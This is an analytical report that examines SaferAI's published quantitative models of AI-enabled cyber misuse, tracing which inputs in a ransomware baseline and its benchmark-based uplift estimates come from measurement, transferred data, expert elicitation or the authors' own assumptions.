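# How much of published quantitative AI risk models rests on data and how much on judgment

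## What a quantitative AI risk model contains, and how to tell data from judgment in it

A quantitative AI risk model estimates how much harm AI systems may cause, or how likely they are to cause it. Most published models concern misuse by criminals who use AI to break into companies or by terrorists who use it to make a pathogen. A few, such as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's six-premise argument, concern AI systems that cause a catastrophe themselves. A model's headline number, the result people cite, may be a sum of money per year, a yearly chance of attack or a single probability.

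Researchers build these models because AI companies' usual safety practice does not include estimating risk. The companies set thresholds for what a system can do, test their systems against them and attach safeguards to each threshold. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) argues that a capability is only the source of a risk, and that the harm also depends on who attacks, whom they attack and by what route. It compares AI with aviation, where the US regulator requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Applying a similar limit to AI would require an estimate of the risk to compare with it. The same organisation, SaferAI, then tried the method on nine kinds of cyberattack. Its report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks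 and colleagues, 2025), advises against using the exact figures for decisions yet.

### The product and the chain

Misuse models mostly share one form:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

In an invented example, 20 criminal groups each make 50 attempts a year, 4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $250,000. That gives 1,000 attempts, 40 successes and $10 million in losses a year. Modellers run the calculation once for attackers without useful help from AI, which gives the baseline, and again for attackers with it. Uplift is the change in an attacker's success, number of attempts or damage that is due to AI. If AI raises attempts by half and doubles the chance of success, annual losses rise from $10 million to $30 million. The SaferAI method separates the number of attackers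 from the attempts per attacker because AI could change either one, by drawing in newcomers or by letting an existing group work faster.

Multiplying averages in this way is correct only if the factors vary independently, and they probably don't. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues concede that more criminals would presumably try an attack that was more likely to succeed, and that their models omit this link. If the link is real, the product is too low.

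The probability of success usually needs a breakdown of its own, since an attack has several steps. SaferAI takes its steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting in, moving through the network and carrying data out. Each step either succeeds or fails, and one failure ends the attack, so that

P(attack succeeds) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

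The words "given step 1" matter a good deal. Suppose half of all groups can get into a network and half can move through it once inside. If the skills are unrelated, a quarter of the groups can do both. If the same groups have both skills, half can do both, and the right figure for the second step is 100%. An expert who answers 50% in that case has estimated the share of all groups that can move through a network, rather than the share of those able to get in, and this halves the result.

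Long chains also magnify small differences of opinion about each step. Five steps at 90% each multiply to 59%, five at 80% to 33%, and five at 70% to 17%. A person asked about a single step might hardly notice the difference between 80% and 70%, but making that change at all five steps cuts the final number roughly in half. Catastrophe estimates such as Carlsmith's use such a chain without the counts of attackers and attempts, so this effect applies to them in full.

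When an attacker has two independent routes to the same goal, the modeller adds the two probabilities and subtracts their product. Routes with a 30% and a 20% chance of success give a combined chance of 44%. A route that nobody thought of adds nothing to this figure. Standard practice is to include a "leak" term, a small extra probability for causes outside the model, but SaferAI set its leak term to zero for simplicity.

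### How the ranges get through to the result

SaferAI draws each of its models as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which every quantity is a node and arrows run from each node to the ones that depend on it, never forming a loop. Each node has a rule that gives the probabilities of its values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. The cyber models start with a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers test AI systems. Arrows lead from that score to the number of attackers, the chance of each step and other quantities. This structure lets an expert answer questions about one node at a time.

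Nobody knows these values exactly, so each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies between them. The modellers fit curves to those answers. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a value for each input from these curves, calculates the result, and repeats the process many times. The results form a distribution with a mean and a range. Carrying the ranges of the inputs through to a range for the result in this way is called uncertainty propagation. In each round, the SaferAI simulation takes all its values from one randomly chosen expert, so if that expert is pessimistic about every step, the pessimism carries through the whole round. The spread of the results reflects the experts' uncertainty about the inputs, not chance variation from year to year.

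The choice of curve also affects the estimate. For quantities without a natural ceiling, such as attempts or dollars, SaferAI uses a curve whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a and b are the lower and upper ends and m is the most likely value. With ends at 2 and 60 and a most likely value of 10, the mean is 17. The upper end, which nobody has observed in a case like this, pulls the mean 70% above the most likely value.

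### Four kinds of input

An input is any value the calculation needs, whether a count, a rate, a probability or the size of a harm. Its source determines whether it is data or judgment.

A measured input is a quantity the model needs that somebody counted or tested directly. One example is the benchmark score at the root of the cyber models. Their reference point for the state of the art in late 2025 is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which completed 55% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles.

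A transferred input was measured on something else, such as another year, group or type of attack, and the modeller used judgment to apply it to the case being modelled. For example, LockBit, a gang that supplied ransomware to criminal partners called affiliates, had 193 affiliates at its height. That number is measured for LockBit, but it is a transferred input in the SaferAI ransomware model, where the modellers used it as a guide to estimate that the three leading gangs have 150 affiliates each.

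Elicited inputs are values that experts or forecasters give in answer to a set question. For the same ransomware scenario, nine security experts took part in a Delphi study, in which experts estimate, see each other's reasons and estimate again. Their estimates included how likely an attacker would be to succeed at a step if an AI system could complete a given benchmark task and nothing harder. There was little alternative to expert judgment because, as Murray and colleagues say in the cyber report, no objectively verifiable data link a benchmark score to an attacker's gains, and a realistic experiment with top-tier state hackers is infeasible.

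An assumed input is one that the authors set themselves. In the ransomware model, for example, the authors assume that one third of affiliates are organised groups of about ten people. Some assumed inputs, such as the leak term of zero, are easy to overlook because they never appear in a table.

Sorting inputs like this takes judgment. The security company Sophos found that attackers got in through an exploited vulnerability in 29% of ransomware incidents at firms with 100 to 250 employees. The ransomware model uses 29% as the share of *groups* that break in this way. Sophos counted real incidents at roughly the right victims, but the share of groups can differ from the share of incidents. If one group out of ten used exploits and caused 29% of the incidents, the share of groups would be 10%. A reader could fairly call the input either measured or transferred.

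From here on, when an input could belong to more than one kind, this report assigns it to the kind nearest to measurement, in the order measured, transferred, elicited, assumed. The 29% therefore counts as measured, but is marked as doubtful. The rule deliberately favours the models. It makes any count of data an upper bound, so a finding that a model rests mostly on judgment can't be the result of sorting inputs too strictly. Where authors publish the components of a composite value, each component counts separately.

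A number that the authors chose remains an assumption even after a specialist approves it, because the specialist did not answer a set question and saw the authors' figure first. Review can still be useful. In one test, the SaferAI team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to a reviewer, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and three planted errors, and a planted error is easier to catch than an honest guess that is off by a factor of two.

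Environmental regulation offers a precedent for keeping transferred values separate from measured ones. In 1997 a technical panel of the US Environmental Protection Agency began work on how to choose input distributions for Monte Carlo analysis. When the panel tried its framework on three exposure factors, it found two main groups of problems, one of which concerned whether the data were representative.

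### Counting inputs, and weighing them

The simplest measure of how much a model rests on data is the share of its inputs that are data. This share is informative, but it depends on how finely the modelers divide the problem. If they split one assumed probability into five assumed steps, the share falls even though the evidence hasn't changed.

A more useful question is which inputs determine the size of the result. For uplift, we can answer it by taking logarithms, which turn gains that multiply into gains that add. In the invented case above, attempts rose by a factor of 1.5 and success by a factor of 2, so the total rose threefold. Success accounts for ln 2 / ln 3, or 63%, of the rise, and attempts account for the other 37%. The SaferAI cyber report uses this measure, which is equivalent to a Shapley value (a rule for dividing credit among contributors) in a model that only multiplies.

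The inputs that contribute most to the uncertainty in an estimate can be quite different from those that contribute most to the estimate itself. Murray and colleagues found that attempts per attacker was not the largest contributor to the rise in harm in any of their nine scenarios, but that all four factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty about that rise.

For models that publish only ranges, a rough formula does the job. Let r be an input's 95th percentile divided by its 5th. If the inputs are independent and each follows a lognormal distribution (one whose logarithm has the familiar bell shape), then

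share of the spread = (ln r)² ÷ the sum of (ln r)² over all inputs

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the variances of independent quantities add. In a bell curve, the 5th and 95th percentiles are about 3.29 standard deviations apart, so ln r is about 3.29 times the standard deviation of the input's logarithm. Squaring ln r gives a fixed multiple of the variance, and that multiple cancels when calculating each input's share of the total.

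A model might have one measured factor, known to within r = 2, and two elicited factors, with r = 10 and r = 5.

| Factor | r | (ln r)² | Share of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 2 | 0.48 | 6% |
| Elicited, first | 10 | 5.30 | 63% |
| Elicited, second | 5 | 2.59 | 31% |

One of the three inputs is data, and it accounts for about 6% of the spread, so measuring it better would hardly help such a model. The 95th percentile of the product is about 18 times the 5th. Knowing the measured factor perfectly would reduce that ratio only to about 17, whereas narrowing the first elicited factor to r = 2 would reduce it to between 6 and 7.

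The formula assumes that inputs are lognormal and independent. The SaferAI curves are not lognormal, probabilities can't be exactly lognormal because they can't exceed 1, and inputs that move together are not independent. The most serious problem is r itself, which for an elicited input is an expert's judgment of how uncertain their own estimate is. An overconfident expert gives too narrow a range, so their input appears to contribute little uncertainty. An assumed input published as a single figure has r = 1, and because the logarithm of 1 is zero, its share is zero however uncertain it is. A small share is therefore reassuring only when the narrow range behind it is well supported.

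### When data and judgment meet in one rate

A single input can also combine data and judgment. This happens with rates of rare events, when the few available observations are not enough to estimate the rate on their own. The modeller starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the rate before considering the new data, and updates it with those observations.

The usual prior for a rate is a Beta distribution, Beta(a, b). Its mean is a/(a + b), and a + b is its effective sample size, the number of observations the prior is worth, as *Bayesian Power‐Based Sample Size Determination for Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* explains. After x events in n trials, the distribution becomes Beta(a + x, b + n − x). The larger a + b is relative to n, the more the prior affects the result, a point that *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* makes about studies that borrow from earlier ones.

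Suppose a modeller believes that about 5% of attempts succeed and represents this belief as Beta(1, 19), a prior with the weight of 20 observations. If 10 trials then produce no successes, the updated distribution is Beta(1, 29), with a mean of 1/30, or 3.3%. The trials supply one third of the weight behind that figure (10 of 30), and the modeller's prior supplies the other two thirds. A reader told only that the modeller "updated on trial data" would easily mistake the 3.3% for a measurement.

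The prior may also come from transferred data, such as one success in 20 attempts from an earlier period. The same review describes discounting such a prior by multiplying both a and b by a number between 0 and 1. At one half, the prior becomes Beta(0.5, 9.5), the estimate falls to 2.5%, and the ten new trials carry half the weight. The discount can be estimated from the data, but often the author chooses it, which makes it another assumed input.

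### Why a stated range does not settle the matter

Reporting a wide range of results addresses only part of the weakness in a model's judgment-based inputs. Uncertainty propagation takes the input distributions as given and calculates the range of results they produce. Prior sensitivity is how far the result moves when other defensible judgments replace the ones in the model, and measuring it requires running the model with those other judgments.

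The 90% range in the Beta example does not reflect how much the result depends on the prior. With the Beta(1, 19) prior and no success in ten trials, the range for the rate runs from 0.2% to 9.8%. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, which treats every rate as equally likely, the same ten trials give a mean of 8.3% and a range that reaches 24%. With a Beta(1, 99) prior, which has a mean of 1%, they give a mean of 0.9%, about a ninth as high. After 1,000 trials without a success, all three priors would give a mean of about 0.1%, so the choice of prior matters most when data are scarce, as they are nearly everywhere in AI risk.

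In *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021) test how much a result depends on the prior by raising the prior to a power slightly above or below 1, which strengthens or weakens it. Squaring the Beta(1, 19) prior changes the 3.3% to 2.1%, and taking its square root gives 4.8%. The method can't shift a prior's centre without changing anything else about it, so it detects only some kinds of dependence. They warn against adjusting a prior until the sensitivity warning disappears, and note that empirical studies seldom report such checks.

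Many elicited inputs in AI risk models have less support than the rate in the example, because no trials follow the experts' judgment, so the distribution they supplied goes into the result unchanged. Using several experts helps a little, since the range then includes their disagreements. The range still leaves out the views of everyone who was not on the panel, and SaferAI approached 43 experts to recruit the nine in its ransomware study.

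If the earlier three-factor model has a median of $10 million a year and an 18-fold range, 90% of its simulated results lie between about $2.4 million and $42 million. Suppose a second panel, equally qualified and equally unsure, estimates one of the elicited factors at a fifth of the first panel's value. The second panel's median is then $2 million, which is below the first panel's 90% range.

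## Incident statistics in a cyber baseline: one ransomware model traced line by line

SaferAI published nine cyber models in December 2025, each combining an attacker, a target and a method. The attackers range from amateurs who trick companies by email to the spies of leading states. They also include thieves who buy passwords, brokers who steal and resell them, groups that flood websites with traffic, ransomware groups (one model for smaller victims and one for large companies) and saboteurs of small and large infrastructure sites. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues counted 560 possible combinations. They kept those that were common or at least realistic, and left out attacks for which they expected AI to make little difference. The nine are therefore not a representative sample of cybercrime, and adding up their results would not give the world's total losses from it.

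Only the baseline for ransomware against small and medium-sized firms appears in full. It fills an appendix of the cyber report, which Murray and colleagues call a working document and published so that others could challenge the estimates. The appendix gives reasons for nearly every value, so a reader can trace those values to a survey, a court record or a guess.

The baseline is supposed to describe attackers whose AI could not solve even the easiest benchmark task later used to estimate uplift. In support, Murray and colleagues point out that most of their statistics predate widespread criminal use of AI, and that GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the 40 Cybench tasks in May 2024. But that is still five tasks, and several of the most important ransomware figures come from surveys published in 2025. If AI helped with some of the attacks in those surveys, the baseline is too high and the uplift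 measured from it is too small.

The attacker in the ransomware model is a criminal group of about ten people with around $1 million in resources. It rents its ransomware from a larger gang for about 20% of each ransom. The group breaks in through an unpatched flaw in internet-facing software, copies the victim's files, encrypts the originals, and demands money both for the key and for keeping the files private (double extortion). The victims have 75 to 250 employees and yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million.

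### From 700 affiliates to ten groups

To estimate how many such groups exist, Murray and colleagues start with eight ransomware gangs, the three leading ones with 150 affiliates each and five others with an assumed 50 each. That makes 700, which four fractions then reduce:

700 × 1/3 × 40% × 40% × 29% ≈ 10

The calculation starts from 700 and takes one third, the assumed share of affiliates that are organised groups of about ten, not one or two people. This gives 200 after rounding. Multiplying by 40%, the share of those groups that attack firms of the right size, gives 80. Multiplying by another 40%, the share that use double extortion, gives 32. The last factor is 29%, the Sophos survey figure for break-ins through an exploited flaw, which gives about 10.

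The starting figure counts the affiliates of only eight gangs, although the modellers conclude from three industry counts that about 80 were active. If the other 72 had just ten affiliates each, the total would be 1,420, and the same fractions would give about 20 groups.

The modellers introduce the 40% for target size with the words "let's assume", although their evidence includes a similar figure from Kovrr, a cyber risk analysis company, which reported that 39% of ransomware attacks hit firms in the same revenue range. Like the 29%, though, this is a share of attacks, and one group can attack firms of several sizes.

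Estimates of the share of ransomware attacks that use double extortion range from 30% to 96%. The high figures count every ransomware case in which attackers stole data, and may include thefts without any encryption. Murray and colleagues used a report's figure of 40.9% for attacks with a second method of extortion, because it was the most directly usable. But they argue that double extortion suits skilled groups like the one in the model better than weaker ones. If so, an average over all attackers is too low for this group. Using the security company Group-IB's figure of 83% instead would put the number of groups at about 19 and nearly double the yearly losses.

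The model's range for the number of groups is 1 to 40, and it comes from running the same chain with lower and higher fractions:

700 × 10% × 25% × 20% × 32% ≈ 1

700 × 50% × 50% × 70% × 32% ≈ 40

Only the three judged fractions vary. The 700 stays fixed, and so does the surveyed share, although it is 32% here and 29% in the central estimate, with no explanation for the difference. Treating 700 as certain makes the range too narrow. Setting all three fractions low together, or all high together, makes it too wide, because independent errors would partly cancel. If each pair of fractions marks a 90% range, the lognormal rule of thumb gives a combined range of about 9-fold, whereas these two lines are 35-fold apart. The two faults have opposite effects, so 1 to 40 may be about right, but the modellers' method gives no reason to treat it as a 90% range.

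### Three routes to 200 attempts

An attempt in this model begins when a group launches an exploit against a device it knows to be vulnerable. Scanning the internet for such devices doesn't count. Murray and colleagues found no counts of such attempts, so they derived the number in three ways.

One derivation of the number of attacks the group attempts each year starts from working time. The modellers assume that half of all attempts fail after a day's work, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter take ten days and may succeed. The average is 4.25 days, which they round up to five. With six of the ten members working on attacks, the group could make six attempts a week. The modellers judged this too many for ten people to manage and halved it, which cuts the yearly total from about 310 to about 150. They call the 150 a realistic limit, but every input to the calculation is their own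 assumption.

Another derivation starts from the number of successful attacks, which the modellers put at three or four per person per year, based on a handful of sources. If 10% of attempts succeed, each person needs about 35 attempts a year, and ten people need 350. In the last derivation, the modellers assume that a group wants one paid ransom a month to keep its members motivated. If 10% of attempts succeed and 30% of those victims pay, the group needs 400 attempts a year.

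Murray and colleagues derived figures of 150, 350 and 400 and chose 200, giving most weight to the working-time figure of 150. The central estimate is a third higher than what they considered a realistic limit. Their range of 75 to 500 includes all three derived figures.

The two larger figures, 350 and 400, assume a success rate of 10%, but multiplying the probabilities for the steps of the attack gives 6.4%. At that rate, the figures rise to 547 and 625, both above the model's upper end of 500. The modellers' final values also conflict with the idea of a monthly ransom. With 200 attempts, a 6.4% success rate and 30% of victims paying, a group collects about four ransoms a year.

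A bigger problem is the unit behind the 350. LockBit had more than 2,500 victims in four years and about 190 affiliates, or roughly three victims per affiliate per year. The RansomHub gang claimed 88 attacks in a month, which comes out at about six per affiliate per year, assuming it had as many affiliates as LockBit. Figures for the weakened LockBit of early 2025 suggest four or five. These are all rates per affiliate, which the model defines as the whole group. Only the US court records of two LockBit affiliates, which show at least four and six successes a year, give rates per person, so multiplying by ten makes sense only for those two men.

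Treating the rate as a plain rate per group errs in the other direction and understates the successes of a group of ten, because many real affiliates work alone. The modellers assume that the 700 affiliates are 200 groups of ten and 500 outfits of one or two people, which makes up to 3,000 people, or 4.3 per affiliate. If successes are proportional to the number of people, 3.5 successes per affiliate means about 8 for a group of ten.

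| Reading of "3.5 successes a year" | Successes per group of ten | Attempts at 10% success | Attempts at 6.4% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per person, as in the model | 35 | 350 | 547 |
| Per affiliate, adjusted for group size | 8.2 | 82 | 128 |
| Per affiliate of any size | 3.5 | 35 | 55 |

Yearly harm depends on attempts multiplied by the success rate, so the column of successes matters more than the other two. If a modeller divides successes by a success rate to get attempts, then multiplies attempts by the same rate, the rate cancels out of the baseline. It still matters for uplift, because AI could change attempts and the success rate by different amounts. The chosen values of 200 attempts and a 6.4% success rate imply 12.8 successful attacks per group per year, about a third of the per-person reading and 1.5 times the reading adjusted for group size.

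### Nine steps and a 6.4% chance

Murray and colleagues set two preparatory steps, finding targets and gathering tools, at 100%, because a group that fails at either never makes an attempt. Nine technical steps remain, each conditional on the ones before it. The last column of the table gives the appendix statistic that comes closest to supporting each value.

| Step | Chance of success | Closest statistic |
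|---|---|---|
| Break in through the flaw | 60% | Counts of flaws with working attack code |
| Run malicious code | 50% | About half of companies have advanced detection software |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 34% of medium-sized companies use multi-factor login |
| Map the network | 85% | 48% of one vendor's alerts concerned network scouting |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 34% of UK businesses keep a backup cut off from the internet |
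| Collect files | 90% | 17% of small businesses encrypt their data |
| Keep control of the malware | 90% | None |
| Send the files out | 85% | None |
| Encrypt files and block recovery | 80% | 57% of attempts to compromise backups succeeded |

The nine values multiply to 6.4%. Only the last row contains the kind of figure the model takes as input, which is how often attackers succeed. Even there, the modellers chose 80% as the central value rather than the 57%, because attackers who have come this far already control much of the network. They based the lower bound of 60% on a similar statistic, that 58% of backups fail during recovery.

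The other statistics count defences or alerts. Even if half of companies own detection software, that figure doesn't measure how often the software stops an intruder, and Murray and colleagues could not tell whether the companies were small. The alert figure is even less useful, because the 48% is a share of the warnings that one vendor issued and so leaves out intruders nobody noticed. For the first step, which has a central value of 60% and a range of 25% to 90%, the appendix discusses defences and the quality of exploits but never derives a number.

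The modellers say openly that the range for administrator rights is wide because good statistical information is lacking. But wide ranges for single steps do not protect the product from a shared error. If the modellers somewhat underestimated small firms' defences in general, their estimate for every step would be too high. Lowering each of the nine values by a tenth would cut the 6.4% to about 2.5%.

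### What an attack costs

The loss per successful attack has two parts, the ransom and the cost of recovery. The ransom estimate starts with a 2025 Sophos survey, in which firms with revenue of $10 million to $50 million paid $106,000 on average. Murray and colleagues treat this as a median and convert it to a mean, which a few very large payments would pull upwards. An earlier Sophos survey put the mean ransom *demand* for firms of this size at $1.7 million and the median demand at $330,000, a ratio of about 5.2. They multiply $106,000 by that ratio to get roughly $550,000. About 30% of negotiations end in payment, according to Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, so the expected ransom is $165,000.

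This calculation takes a ratio based on demands in one year and applies it to payments in another. The appendix is also inconsistent about the underlying figures, since an earlier passage gives $330,000 as the average payment and $109,000 as the average demand. An alternative to the 30% figure was 56%, the share of firms in a Sophos survey that had paid and recovered their data. The modellers preferred the lower figure, partly because several sources reported that victims were becoming less willing to pay and partly because Sophos may have asked only about each firm's worst incident.

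LockBit's record allows a rough check of the model's $165,000 ransom. Its victims in the United States paid $91 million in about 1,700 attacks, or $53,000 per attack, counting those that earned nothing. That is about a third of the model's figure. One of the two affiliates in the court records extorted $1.9 million in at least 12 attacks, or at most $158,000 per attack. Because the ransom makes up only a fifth of the loss, replacing $165,000 with $53,000 lowers the total by 14%.

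Recovery costs matter much more. The modellers rounded a single survey result, $638,000 for firms with 100 to 250 employees, to $650,000. This is the best supported of the central values, because companies of nearly the right size reported the same cost that the model estimates. But Sophos asked about each firm's most significant attack, which probably raises the average. The result also varies greatly from year to year. In the 2024 survey, firms in the model's revenue range reported $1.5 million, and using that figure would double the total.

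The survey average may also include attacks that only partly succeeded, such as theft without encryption. The model leaves out losses from such attacks because it assigns a loss only when every step succeeds.

Other industry figures for ransoms seem less reliable. The security company CrowdStrike is the source for an average *payment* of $2.73 million in 2024, up from $1.82 million in 2023. IBM is the source for an average *demand* of $2.73 million in 2024. In the Sophos surveys, the same amounts are the mean *recovery costs* for 2024 and 2023. One match could be a coincidence, but with two, companies have probably been repeating one survey's results under new labels. Murray and colleagues did not base their estimate on the $2.73 million, but they listed it among four seemingly independent figures when they compared sources.

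### The total and the modellers' own checks

The central values multiply to

10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $815,000 ≈ $104 million a year

Murray and colleagues report $102 million because they round the loss to $0.8 million, and they note that the figure is a simple multiplication. Neither that figure nor the unrounded product is the mean of their simulation, which draws each input from a distribution that is often skewed. For the number of groups, using 1 and 40 as the ends of the distribution gives a mean of 13.5, about a third above the central value of 10.

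The modellers checked the result against two outside figures. A group would take in about $2.1 million in ransoms a year, or $210,000 per member before costs. They found this plausible, though low compared with the $1.9 million that one LockBit affiliate extorted in three years. The second check was against worldwide ransom payments. The ten groups have 100 members in total, a thirtieth of the 3,000 people assumed to work in ransomware, and take in about $20 million a year. If everyone earned the same, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year. Chainalysis put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million.

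This second check deserves more prominence than the end of an appendix, because it tests the number of groups, their attempts, their success rate and the ransom together against the world total. It can also help choose between the three readings of the LockBit records. Ransoms would total about $1.7 billion at 35 successes per group, twice the Chainalysis figure, and about $400 million at 8.2, half that figure. The model's 12.8 fits better than either. However, the check depends on the assumed 3,000 people, and doubling that number would double the estimated total. It also doesn't test the recovery cost, which accounts for four fifths of the losses.

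### Why failed attacks leave so few records

Attempts and success rates are the weakest inputs, for reasons that have little to do with this particular model. In their discussion of limitations, Murray and colleagues explain that attackers publish very little, and typically only about successful attacks. Victims often stay silent to protect their reputation, and they can report only the attacks they detect. Criminals do not publish their staffing, their costs or the number of campaigns they launch. Success rates for single steps, broken down by type of attacker and defender, are rare. The public record therefore contains many victims but no reliable count of attempts, which is needed to calculate a success rate.

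Sources that do count attempts use a different definition. One source in the appendix reports 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, which would be about 160,000 for each of 3,000 people, or some 450 per person per day. The modellers rejected this figure because they thought such counts probably treat every phishing email or scan as an attack. The number can change by a factor of thousands depending on how an attempt is defined, and vendors seldom publish their definitions.

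Ransomware statistics also go out of date quickly. After police disrupted LockBit in February 2024, its affiliates' average payout fell to about $30,000 that year and about $5,000 in 2025. Another gang, Cl0p, has largely switched from double extortion to simple data theft. The ransomware baseline combines LockBit's size at its peak with a double-extortion share from 2023 and recovery costs from 2025, so it does not represent any single year.

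Private companies hold better records. Murray and colleagues suggest that future models could use a privileged dataset like the one Rodriguez and colleagues analysed in 2025, which came from Google's threat intelligence group and its security firm Mandiant. Such firms investigate break-ins from the inside and can see where an attack stalled. Their data could probably improve the step probabilities, though it would still leave out attempts that no victim noticed.

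### One reviewer, and the inputs by kind

To compensate for poor data, the modellers used wide ranges and had each baseline reviewed by one specialist. They typically accepted the reviewer's suggested changes. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a risk of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. They propose having several experts build models and then agree on one, which would cost more.

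A reviewer has little basis for objecting to an estimate when the evidence behind it is vague. Given the same list of defences as the rationale, a specialist might well have accepted either 45% or 75% for the break-in step, yet using the higher value raises the total by two thirds. The appendix does not mark which values the reviewer changed. The baseline values also influence the uplift estimates, because the experts who later made those estimates received them as context.

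The table sorts the baseline's 22 inputs by kind. The 200 attempts count as one input because no formula connects them to the three derivations. A value counts as transferred if the evidence for it includes a figure for the same sort of quantity, such as one success rate used as a guide to another. No value is elicited, because the nine-member Delphi panel estimated only the effect of AI. The data are concentrated at the start and end of the calculation, in the number of groups and the losses. Attempts and success, in the middle, account for 12 inputs, and among these only the encryption step has any data behind it, and those data are transferred.

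| Kind | Number | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Measured, all doubtful | 3 | Share of groups using exploits (29%); typical ransom payment ($106,000); recovery cost ($650,000) |
| Transferred | 6 | Affiliates per leading gang (150); share attacking firms of this size (40%); share using double extortion (40%); success at encryption (80%); ratio of mean to median ransom (5.2); share of victims who pay (30%) |
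| Elicited | 0 | None |
| Assumed | 13 | Affiliates per smaller gang (50); share that are groups of ten (one third); attempts per group (200); two preparatory steps (100% each); eight other attack steps (50% to 90%) |

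## Benchmark scores turned into estimates of attacker uplift

To estimate how much AI adds to the losses in the ransomware baseline, SaferAI replaces ten of the baseline's values with new ones, selected by a benchmark score, and reruns the simulation. The score is a measurement, but people, or a language model playing the part of people, supplied the new values by answering hypothetical questions.

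### How a score selects an estimate

The modellers start with a list of test tasks in order of difficulty and choose a few along it. For each one, they ask an expert to imagine that the criminals have an AI system able to solve that task and all the easier ones, but nothing harder. The expert then estimates, for example, the criminals' new chance of breaking in or how many attacks they would now attempt in a year. The answers for five tasks make a small lookup table. To assess a real AI system, the modellers find the hardest task it can solve and read the estimates from that task's row.

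Suppose an expert estimates that a group has a 60% chance of breaking in without AI, 62% with an AI that solves only the easiest of five tasks, and 66%, 75%, 85% and 95% with AIs that solve up to the second, third, fourth and fifth tasks. If the best AI so far could solve up to the second task and a new one solves up to the fourth, the risk model raises the chance from 66% to 85%. The test shows only that the new AI solves two more tasks, and the size of the increase, 19 points, comes from the expert's judgment. If another expert had estimated 66% for the second task and 70% for the fourth, the same test result would have raised the chance by only 4 points.

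Murray and colleagues reviewed more than 20 cyber benchmarks and rejected most, often because they consisted of multiple-choice questions or relied on a language model to grade the answers. They kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver attacks a small prepared system to find a hidden string of text. It measures a puzzle's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. BountyBench uses real vulnerabilities from bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. It tests whether an AI system can detect, exploit or patch each flaw. Murray and colleagues used the detection results because detection is the hardest of the three tasks.

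BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so even the order of its tasks in this half of the model is a judgment. The modellers had a language model rank the tasks in four different ways, merged the rankings, and asked a security expert to check part of the result.

Each of the ten inputs depends on a single benchmark. BountyBench scores set the chances of breaking in, running malicious code and gaining administrator rights, as well as the number of groups and their attempts. Cybench scores set the chances of spreading through the network, encrypting the files and getting the victim to pay, as well as the ransom and the recovery cost. Murray and colleagues admit that neither benchmark suits the spread through the network or the negotiation with the victim, and that the size of the ransom probably has little to do with either. They chose Cybench for the ransom because it includes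 cryptography puzzles, and better encryption might give the criminals a stronger bargaining position.

### From a percentage to a hardest task

Real test results don't match the lookup table exactly, because no AI system solves tasks in strict order of difficulty. For Cybench, the modellers started from Anthropic's result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55% of the 37 tasks Anthropic could run, or about 20. They counted the tasks Anthropic had not run as failures and assumed that the 20 solved were the 20 easiest. The hardest of those took the fastest human team 45 minutes. The system actually solved nearly all the tasks that took humans less than 21 minutes, about half of those that took between 21 and 90 minutes, and 14% of the longer ones.

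The conversion for BountyBench is odder, because it adds up difficulty ranks. The best system the modellers knew of, OpenAI's Codex with the o3-high model, had detected five flaws, given three tries at each. In SaferAI's ranking of 47 tasks from easiest to hardest, those five are at positions 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. The first 14 positions add up to 105 and the first 15 to 120, so the modellers treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them. By the same rule, a system that solved only the two hardest tasks (46 + 47 = 93) would count as able to solve the 13 easiest.

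The human experts had given estimates for only five tasks per benchmark, so the modellers had to fall back on an easier task. On Cybench, they used an 11-minute task instead of a 45-minute one. On BountyBench, they chose a task that is ranked 13th in their text but 16th in their table, above the limit of 14. If the table is right, their rule should have led them to the task ranked third. The human estimates for late 2025 therefore describe an AI system that is too weak on Cybench and possibly too strong on BountyBench.

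In every row, the modellers assume that all the attackers in the scenario use AI, that no safeguard stops them, and that defenders stay as they were. If AI tripled the harm done by each group that used it, but only half the groups got working access, total harm would double, not triple.

The modellers also didn't ask the experts about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time, to save them time. Four of the nine technical steps in the ransomware model therefore keep their baseline values however good the AI becomes. All four succeed in 59% of attempts, so the modelled chance of a successful attack can never exceed that.

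### A pilot on one step of an attack

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, first tried the method on a single input. This was the chance that a criminal group would create and deploy working malware after its targeted phishing emails to an S&P 500 company had succeeded. The experts started from an estimate of 25% for a group without AI, which professional forecasters had made in a separate study. They then gave a new estimate for each of five Cybench tasks. The easiest task had taken the fastest human team 7 minutes, and the hardest had taken five and a half hours.

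The pilot, published in March 2025, put the chance at 30–35% with the models of that time and at 40–65% with a system that could solve nearly all of Cybench. The first range depends on a curve that the team fitted through the experts' answers, because the team did not ask the experts about models at that level. In tests in late 2024, the leading models reliably solved most tasks that had taken humans up to 32 minutes, and few harder ones, which places them between the first two tasks in the pilot, at 7 and 42 minutes.

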